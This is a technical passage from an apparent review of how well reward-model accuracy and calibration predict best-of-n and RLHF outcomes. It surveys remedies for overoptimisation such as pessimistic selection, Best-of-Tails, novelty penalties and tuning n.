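Gui and colleagues made the most direct comparison of predictors. They used public data from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). PPE covers five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, short Python programs and following precise instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts, and each prompt has 32 responses from one of four language models, each marked correct or incorrect. Frick and colleagues removed nearly all prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct, so the choice of response matters on the prompts that remain.

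Gui and colleagues used scores from 13 reward models on the five tasks, which made 65 model-task pairs. For each pair they computed tail excess, here the fraction correct among the four top-scored responses minus the fraction correct among all 32. Tail excess was negative in six pairs, all on the Python task.

| Reward model, on Python programs | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 (points) |
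|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

All of these failures extend beyond a narrow upper tail. The four reward models with rank accuracy below 50% do best at n = 1, where the response is chosen at random. The two above 50% do best at n = 2. This fits Yano and colleagues' result that a second draw helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. A developer measuring only rank accuracy would have seen that all six models were close to useless on this task, or worse.

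The wrong programs that scored highly tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of the function. All six reward models scored the same pool of programs, so these differences describe only one set of mistakes. They also don't establish what caused the high scores.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models in the table also changed sign between language models. Testing a reward model on one language model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another's, even on the same task.

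### Tail excess compared with rank accuracy

Gui and colleagues tested prediction by splitting the prompts for each pair into two halves. They used one half to compute the predictors and choose a cap on n, and the other half to measure how much the cap improved accuracy over best-of-32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests. The cap clearly helped in only nine of them, eight on Python programs and one on science questions.

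The table shows how well three measures identified those nine tests. AUC is the probability that a measure assigns more risk to a random test where the cap clearly helped than to a random test where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is higher when more of the nine are among the tests rated riskiest, and guessing gives about 0.07.

| Predictor | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
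|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

Tail excess and rank accuracy are statistically indistinguishable. With nine tests of one kind and 121 of the other, each AUC compares 1,089 pairs, and the two AUCs differ by the equivalent of about a dozen pairs. Computing tail excess from the top two responses instead of the top four lowers its AUC to 0.972, matching rank accuracy. The two measures also predicted the size of the gain equally well, with rank correlations of about 0.25 each.

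The spread of the top scores can be measured without labels, but it did no better than chance at predicting how the selected outputs turned out, because it doesn't show whether those outputs are correct.

These results don't show that rank accuracy would reveal a defect confined to the top 1% of scores. Such a defect can barely change rank accuracy, because only 2% of random pairs include an output from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues make the same point, and note that the reward models with bad tails in PPE also happened to have low rank accuracy. With 32 responses per prompt, the data could hardly have shown a very rare defect making the two measures disagree.

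### What the caps gained

The rule that Gui and colleagues tested keeps n = 32 unless tail excess is negative in the first half of the data, in which case it uses whichever n did best in that half. Over all 65 pairs, this raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Essentially all of the benefit came from the six pairs in the table above, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points.

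They compared this with a softer rule that picks at random from all 32 responses, favoring higher-ranked ones, and uses the first half of the data to set how strongly it favors them. The softer rule gained 9.2 points on the six pairs and 0.68 over all 65, which implies a loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The difference between the two rules over all pairs could be due to chance.

For four of the six reward models, the best cap was n = 1, which means the developer shouldn't use them to choose among Python programs. The developer could draw the same conclusion from a rank accuracy below 50%.

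To check the method, Gui and colleagues ran it on a scorer that simply prefers longer answers. The scorer had negative tail excess on all five tasks, so the test can detect failures outside Python, even though it found none there among the 13 real reward models.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

Rank accuracy in these tests compares responses to the same prompt. Landesberg found that a common alternative, the correlation between scores and true values pooled across all prompts, was misleading. He used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from two Llama models under different settings. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and existing quality labels served as the true values.

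The overall correlation was 0.47, but choosing the top-scored response recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. About 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% in the scores came from differences between prompts. Agreement between scores and labels on those differences raises the overall correlation without helping best-of-n. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels, the correlation fell to 0.27.

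There is a simple reason to expect this second number to resemble recovery. Suppose that scores and true values within a prompt are both normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$. If $c_n$ is the average maximum of n such draws, the highest score averages $c_n$ and the true value behind it averages $\rho c_n$. A perfect selector would get $c_n$. Recovery is therefore

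$$\frac{\rho\,c_n}{c_n}=\rho,$$

whatever n is. This predicts 27%, somewhat above the actual 21%. Ties probably account for part of the gap. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, and best-of-n has to choose among tied responses at random.

Landesberg then tried five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
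|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Correlation within prompts is much closer to the recovery rate than the overall correlation is. But the overall correlation ranks all five judges correctly, while the correlation within prompts swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The overall correlation would therefore have been enough to pick the best of these judges. It is a poorer guide to how much a judge will help, and to comparisons between datasets. On PPE's maths problems, for example, the overall correlation was lower than in the main test (0.38 against 0.47), but recovery was higher (30% against 21%).

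Correlation within prompts can also fail to predict recovery, because it measures agreement over all the candidates, while recovery depends on the top-scored one. Landesberg also tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2 and found a correlation of 0.29 within prompts but a recovery of only 2%. A pilot with 24 prompts, in which one language model wrote all four responses, gave the same two numbers and an overall correlation of 0.70. Recovery rates have therefore ranged from 2% to 30% when the correlation within prompts was about 0.3.

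The candidates in a test also affect its result. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart. A test should therefore use responses about as similar as the ones the developer will choose among.

### Separate scores or direct comparisons?

If coarse scores cause many of the ties, asking a judge which of two responses is better might help. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both recovery figures were inflated by 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad response. GPT-5 often detected differences that its separate scores had missed. Among pairs with tied scores but different labels, it nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time.

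The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge chose the best of four responses by comparing every pair. This takes six comparisons per prompt instead of four scores. Compared with scoring each response separately, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times as high as in the main test, so the results of the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that a good result on pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice among four.

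### Accuracy as a predictor across many reward models

Wen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether accuracy benchmarks correlate with a reward model's later performance. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the question with far more reward models than the other studies here. In most of their benchmark, a reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and its accuracy is how often it scores the correct one highest, so guessing would give 25%.

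RewardBench 2 scored 113 reward models. A separate language model then wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which covered maths, code, factual questions, reasoning, chat and instruction following, and each reward model chose the best response to each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the responses it chose. Scores on the factuality questions were the best single predictor.

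This is strong evidence that accuracy can distinguish good reward models from bad ones for best-of-16, but weaker evidence that it can identify the best of several good ones, because a high correlation is easier to get when the models vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues also trained many of the 113 models themselves, using different settings, so these aren't 113 independent designs.

### Results after training

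Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training, and a version trained by another method on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but all those with RewardBench 2 scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave averages close to 60.3. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 therefore helped to rule out bad reward models but didn't help to choose among the rest.

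The reward model's starting model mattered more. Results were much worse with some high-accuracy reward models that came from a different starting model than the language model they were training. Results dropped less when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The problem persisted with a weaker KL penalty, and other accuracy benchmarks also failed to predict it. Razin and colleagues had found that accuracy also misses the variance of a reward model's scores.

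For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a copy of the language model saved during training) over a variety of settings, which makes their experiment less informative about errors at the top of the range. If true value rose and then fell during a run, the reported result would come from near the peak. The experiment therefore shows how much each reward model could help, but not how much damage it would do if training went on too long.

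Frick and colleagues measured outcomes with human votes instead of benchmarks. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scored response to every prompt with one of random rank, then used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the top-scored one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on pairs of responses from the trained models and three untrained ones, without knowing which model wrote which response.

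The nine trained models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. A 44-point gap means users prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement or a slight decline, within a margin of error of about 10 points.

Of PPE's 12 metrics, rank accuracy on human preferences best predicted the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.71 in the published figures for all prompts. With nine reward models, the 95% interval is about 0.09 to 0.93. Measures of whether a reward model put 20 existing chatbots in the right order had almost no correlation with those scores. Scores on the original RewardBench, the most widely used test at the time, had a negative correlation. Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked nine reward models that performed well on RewardBench, and a benchmark often predicts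 poorly when every candidate scores highly on it.

PPE also includes direct measures of selection, such as the fraction of best-of-32 winners that are correct. These predicted the Arena scores less well than rank accuracy and AUC did on the same tasks. Frick and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that best-of-32 measures may matter less for direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of responses, than for algorithms that keep generating new responses and so carry a higher risk of overoptimisation.

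A reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt, such as coding or maths, predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy over categories, with a correlation of up to 0.80. A possible explanation suggested in the paper is that a language model in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak. With only nine reward models, an improvement of this size could also be due to chance.

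### How the studies compare

| Study | Scorers compared | Use of the scores | Outcome | What tracked the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | 13 reward models on 5 tasks | Best-of-32 | Correctness | Tail excess and rank accuracy, about equally |
| Landesberg | 5 judges | Best-of-4 | Quality labels | Correlation within prompts for the level, overall correlation for the order |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 reward models | Best-of-16 | Benchmark scores | Accuracy (correlation 0.87) |
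| Malik and colleagues | 17 reward models | PPO | Benchmark scores | Accuracy among weak reward models, then a shared starting model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 reward models | Direct preference optimisation | Human votes | Rank accuracy on human preferences |

The studies tested predictors on tasks of different difficulty. Gui and colleagues measured tail excess and rank accuracy on the same task and the same language models' outputs as the result they were predicting, and held out only the prompts. Malik and colleagues predicted results on other benchmarks with responses from another language model. The AUC of 0.97 for rank accuracy is therefore not directly comparable to the correlation of 0.87 for benchmark accuracy. A developer who has only a published benchmark score is in the situation Malik and colleagues tested.

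None of the best-of-n tests uses a large n. At n = 32, only 28% of winners come from the top 1% of outputs, compared with 92% at n = 256. Rank accuracy has predicted results well in tests where most winners came from below the top 1%, which is little evidence of how well it would predict them with n in the hundreds. The studies also overlap, because Gui and colleagues used PPE's responses and all nine of the reward models that Frick and colleagues trained with.

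### Is calibration error a good predictor?

Only one of PPE's 12 metrics, the Brier score, resembles a calibration measure. It is normally the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so it reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate different cases. But PPE computes it from a reward model's confidence about how 20 chatbots rank against each other, not its confidence about individual outputs. The score's correlation with the Arena scores in the published figures is −0.06, with an interval of roughly −0.70 to 0.63. Nine reward models would be too few to show whether the score was useful even if it measured confidence about individual outputs.

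Landesberg came closer to a test by changing calibration directly. He recalibrated all five judges with non-decreasing functions, which raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Such a small change in recovery is expected, because these functions never reverse the order of two candidates. Correlation within prompts also rose by 10%, so it too can improve without better choices. When he added response length to the recalibration, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges agreed with the labels less often on pairs they didn't score as equal. He attributes the gain to broken ties.

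This experiment shows that recalibrating a given judge doesn't make it better at choosing. Reward models with a low ECE from the start may still tend to be better ones. Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate, and accuracy there predicts best-of-16 results, with a correlation of 0.87. But these two findings don't establish how well ECE predicts best-of-16 results. If ECE had a correlation of 0.5 with benchmark accuracy (counting lower ECE as better), its correlation with best-of-16 results could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86.

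Other studies change calibration and accuracy together. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that combining several reward models improved both accuracy and ECE on summarisation and helpfulness data, and then used the ensemble to train language models. Any benefit in training could come from either improvement. *ACE-RLHF* (2025), on feedback for programming students, tried to relate ECE to results under best-of-n and PPO, but it trained only two reward models, which is too few to establish a relationship.

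*SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering agents, concludes on theoretical grounds that a calibrated score does not systematically bias the expected training update, and that a higher ECE typically makes training less stable.

The conclusion about bias needs another condition. Using the score $r$ instead of the true outcome $c$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) changes the expected update by

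$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-c)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the change to the language model's parameters that makes attempt $y$ more likely. Calibration makes $r-c$ average zero at each score, but the product can still have a nonzero average if attempts with the same score differ in both quality and $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. For example, a reward model that gives every attempt the overall success rate has an ECE of zero. Its expected update is also zero, so the language model learns nothing, whereas the true outcomes would have taught it to succeed more often. Conversely, adding 0.2 to every score can raise the ECE by 0.2 without changing the expected update at all. As with calibration after selection, the error has to be uncorrelated with what the procedure does to outputs that have the same score.

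Much of the data for a direct test may already exist. Thies and colleagues computed ECE for reward models on RewardBench 2, and Malik and colleagues have best-of-16 results for 113 reward models, probably including some of the same ones. About 30 models with both measurements would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The test would need to compare models of similar accuracy, because otherwise a low ECE might predict good results only because accurate reward models tend to be well calibrated.

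## What can be done about errors among top-scored outputs?

If top-scored outputs turn out worse than their scores, a developer can correct the estimate of their value, change the rule that chooses them, or search less hard for high scores. Correcting the estimate reduces overstatement, but it usually doesn't change which outputs are chosen, so the regret stays the same. Changing the rule or limiting the search can reduce both overstatement and regret, but loses true value if the high scores were right. Improving the reward model itself, for example by refining rubrics on strong responses, reduces the need for all three corrections.

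### Recalibrating on the winners

The most direct correction is to label a sample of selected outputs and fit a new map from score to true value on those outputs alone. In Microsoft's advertising test, this correction removed 60–80% of the calibration error at the stages where the scores mattered. But the new scores can change which outputs are selected, which makes the new map wrong.

McMahan and Muralidharan give an example with two ads that have the same prediction. Users click on one 70% of the time and on the other 10% of the time, and the advertisers bid 4 and 2 per click, respectively. The search engine shows every ad whose bid times prediction is at least 1.

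| Prediction for both ads | Ads shown | Click rate among shown ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Both | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Only the better one | 0.7 |

Recalibrating on the shown ads changes a prediction of 0.7 to 0.4, and recalibrating again changes it back to 0.7. This cycle never ends, because no prediction high enough to show an ad matches the actual rate among the ads that are then shown.

Even a stable prediction can be a bad one. Suppose that showing an ad costs 1 and that 201 ads share a prediction. One ad has a bid of 2.0 and a click rate of 50%, 100 have bids of 1.9 and click rates of 100%, and 100 have bids of 1.8 and click rates of 0%. With a prediction of 0.5, the system shows only the first ad. The prediction is exactly right for that ad, but the system earns nothing. With a prediction of 0.54, the system would also show the 100 ads with bids of 1.9 and earn 90, but the prediction would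 be badly miscalibrated for the ads shown.

Somani and colleagues weakened this loop by fitting their map on all ads that reached the auction, including those the auction rejected. The recalibrated scores have much less influence on which ads reach the auction than on which ads users see. The researchers still recommend refitting the map periodically.

With best-of-n, a strictly increasing recalibration never changes which candidate wins, so it can't start a cycle in which recalibration changes the selected outputs and the new selection needs recalibrating. That cycle can start if the recalibration also uses features such as length, which may reorder the candidates, or if the developer trains the language model against the new scores.

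### Correcting without new labels

Somani and colleagues also describe a method from *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022), which corrects the bias from picking the highest of many noisy click-rate estimates. It uses estimates of each prediction's variance and a set of unlabelled candidates. In the simple normal case, the noise variance and the spread of the scores are enough to calculate the Bayesian shrinkage weight. But Somani and colleagues point out that a correction for noise can't remove errors caused by a selection rule that uses information missing from the score.

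A different approach is to ask which true values would make the winner's estimate unsurprising, given that it won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this for winners in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Suppose two estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the runner-up's estimate is $v_2$, the winner's estimate must exceed $v_2$, so it follows a normal distribution cut off below $v_2$. We can then find the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of that distribution.

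| Winner's estimate | Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.97 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.69 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | −4.84 |

The correction is close to zero for a clear winner but absurdly large for a near tie. Beating the cutoff by only 0.1, for example, would be typical only if the winner's true value were far below the cutoff. *Valuing Winners* reports that Andrews and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid procedure that limits the length of the confidence interval near ties. In that paper's simulations, the hybrid was more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

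Both methods require a known noise level, and neither can detect a reward model's systematic errors.

### Measuring the winner again

Measuring the chosen option again avoids these assumptions, because the new measurement's errors played no part in the choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested how much this helps when a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and replaced the current version if the best new one scored higher. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions.

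Their main experiment used small Qwen2.5 models on classification and school maths tasks, with eight runs for each condition and hypotheses fixed in advance. The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, where the smaller model's gain in true accuracy rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference to true accuracy on the maths task.

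Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, which suggests being stricter about accepting them. If the measurement errors are independent and normal, the best rule is to accept the best-scoring rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^*=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite, $s$ the standard deviation of those effects, and $e$ that of the measurement error. If rewrites lose 3 points on average, with $s=3$ and $e=6$, the threshold is 12 points.

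None of the stricter rules tested did better than simple loops that keep a rewrite whenever it scores higher. Accepting a rewrite only if its estimated true gain was positive, using a prior from a pilot run, left accuracy 2.1 points below that of the simple loops (standard error 1.1). Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half left accuracy 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2). Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered accuracy on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two model sizes. Strict rules reject real improvements as well as false ones. Hu and Tang suggest that the simple loops may already be stricter than they look, because a lucky score for the current instructions makes those instructions harder to replace.

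After 19 rounds, scoring the original and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement in the reported gain and cut the typical error (root mean square) from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This scoring took a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-question loop. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, so distinguishing small improvements would take a few hundred questions.

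For best-of-n, the equivalent is to label winners on new prompts.

### When does a better estimate change the decision?

Suppose a company is choosing between two new designs worth 10 and 9, and the one worth 9 gets the highest estimate, 12. That estimate is 3 above the chosen design's true value and 2 above the best design's. The regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best design, is 1. *Valuing Winners* shows that the regret always equals the first overstatement minus the second, so reducing one overstatement does not necessarily reduce the other.

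If switching is free, the company should still switch after correcting the 12 to 9. If switching costs 2, it should not switch, because the true gain is 1 rather than the estimated 4. A correction therefore matters when the choice depends on the size of the estimate, as when a developer shows an answer only if it is probably correct.

In the paper's simulations of two-treatment experiments, choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest. Cross-fitting was best for forecasting the winner's performance when the treatments were equal or similar. It involves choosing a winner on one part of the data, evaluating it on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the forecast was best with no correction. Corrections also add noise, which can make it harder to confirm that a new treatment beats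 the existing one.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues change how an output is selected, replacing best-of-n with a randomised rule that favours high scores less strongly. For scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and a caution setting $\beta$, the rule works as follows.

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(s-\lambda,0)$ over these outputs equals $\beta$.
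3. Go through a batch of outputs in turn. Reject any that score below $\lambda$, and accept each of the others with probability $(s-\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\lambda)$. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more random output.

The table applies the rule to the running example, where scores are evenly spread and the top 1% are 0.5 too high. At $\beta=0.02$ the cutoff is 0.8, so the rule accepts an output scoring 0.9 with probability 0.5. N is large enough that step 4 hardly ever applies.

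| Rule | Cutoff | True value if all scores are right | True value with the error in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.979 | 0.833 |
| Best-of-14 | – | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| Best-of-256 | – | 0.996 | 0.534 |

With this faulty reward model, best-of-n works best at n = 14, but still does slightly worse than the pessimistic rule at $\beta=0.02$. Both have the same average score, but the pessimistic rule selects fewer of the very highest-scored outputs. Once N is large enough, drawing more outputs doesn't change the pessimistic rule's results, whereas best-of-n keeps moving towards the faulty region.

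The rule approximates the policy with the highest average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty on the squares of the probability ratios $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. These squares also limit overstatement. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the scores over the base policy's outputs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[|s-v|\bigr]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{2}\right]\varepsilon^2}.$$

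Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$, the loss relative to a good comparison policy is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, and that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For best-of-n, even with the best n, the bound on the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Making the errors eight times smaller cuts the pessimistic method's bound by a factor of eight, but the best-of-n bound by a factor of only about four. However, the right $\beta$ depends on the size of the errors and on how often the base policy produces good outputs, and developers usually know neither.

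The table compares the two rules on answers by the language model Phi-3-Mini. It gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (college maths and chemistry) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
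| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule helped most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-n made answers worse than random choice. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but did not tune n.

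### Adapting to the distribution of scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the amount of caution separately for each prompt. They argue that if many outputs score near the maximum, strong selection gains little and the risk from errors dominates. If high scores are rare, only strong selection will find them. (They call many scores near the maximum a heavy tail, which is unrelated to the heavy-tailed errors of earlier sections.)

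With scores between 0 and 1, the method takes the K highest of the N scores, where K is about $\sqrt N$, and computes

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-s_{(K+1)}}{1-s_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $\kappa_0$ is a constant. It then returns one of the N outputs at random, with probability proportional to $[1+(\alpha-1)s/\lambda]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. Here $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of selection. When $\alpha$ is near 1, this weight grows exponentially with the score, and when $\alpha$ is near 2, it grows only linearly.

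Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n's performance often peaked and then declined, while the pessimistic rule's levelled off early. Best-of-Tails beat both in some cases, such as Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH, and roughly matched the better of the two in others.

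Their formula for the pessimistic rule omits the cutoff that Huang and colleagues use. Without it, linear weights on evenly spread scores can't favour high scores more than best-of-2 does, however small $\lambda$ is. This may partly explain why the pessimistic rule levelled off early in their comparison.

The method sets $\alpha$ without labels, but $\hat\kappa$, like the spread of the top scores, doesn't measure whether the high scores are right. The estimate is also noisy. At N = 64 it uses eight scores, so its standard error is about 35% under the method's assumptions.

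### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual outputs. They assume that a reward model is reliable on typical outputs and makes its worst errors on unusual ones. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical outputs from the language model. The network does this badly on unusual outputs, so its squared error measures how unusual an output is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each output's score and returns the output with the highest result.

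The network was trained on answers to GSM8K questions that were not marked as right or wrong, and tested with the OASST reward model and Llama-3.2-3B. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Task | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

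The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar output worked better than combining the two. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In the paper's example of a bad choice, the output the reward model scored highest was wrong and also ignored the required answer format, which the penalty easily detects. These results show that the penalty helps when the reward model is poor. They don't show how much it hurts when the reward model is good, and an unusual but excellent solution would also lose points.

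An older way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and average them, or to distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that such ensembles help to mitigate overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Shared errors are one reason. If each of $k$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average has error variance

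$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. In the earlier example of 100 options with equal signal and noise, five models would raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to 1.98, while perfect scores would give 2.51. If all the models overrate the same bad output, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

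### Choosing how hard to search

Khalaf and colleagues limit the search with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses outputs with known scores and true values to find the n at which the selected output's true value peaks. HedgeTune can also tune two related rules. Soft best-of-n picks one of n outputs at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the output's score. A larger $\lambda$ makes it more like ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with n set to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$.

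Best-of-Poisson closely approximates training with a KL penalty. If scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score. A developer could therefore use it to estimate the effect of different penalties without training a model for each one.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that any bounded true value changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem is too general, since true value changes direction twice in the running example. It holds for best-of-n if the response curve changes direction at most once. Otherwise, it is safer to estimate true value at every n that the labelled pool allows.

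### The cost when high scores were right

In the running example, switching from best-of-64 to the pessimistic rule at $\beta=0.02$ would lower true value from 0.985 to 0.933 if every score were right. The loss was much smaller in experiments by Huang and colleagues. With Llama-RM, for which best-of-n worked well, the pessimistic rule's lift was at most 0.9 points lower than best-of-n's. But they chose $\beta$ by looking at the results, which requires labelled outcomes.

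Best-of-Tails can't adjust in this way without labels. Hsu and colleagues usually set $\kappa_0$ to the median of $\hat\kappa$ over all prompts, so about half of the prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5 even if the reward model is perfect. A developer who uses labels to choose a cap on n can leave it at the maximum when the scores are sound, although chance errors in the labelled sample may still lead them to choose an unnecessarily low cap.

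| Remedy | Labelled outcomes needed | Cost if high scores were right |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating on winners | Yes, for winners | Labelling |
| Correcting for noise, or inference on winners | No new ones, but the noise level must be known | Too large a correction if the noise estimate is too high; wide intervals near ties |
| Fresh measurement | Yes, for the winner | Labelling |
| Pessimistic selection | To choose β | Lower true value if β is too large |
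| Best-of-Tails | Not for α, but to check the other settings | Weaker selection on many prompts |
| Penalty on unfamiliar outputs | Not for training, but to choose the penalty's size | Loss of unusual good outputs |
| Ensemble | Preference data to train the models | Several times the scoring cost |
| HedgeTune or a cap on n | Yes, across the ranks that selection uses | Labelling; an occasional unnecessary cap |
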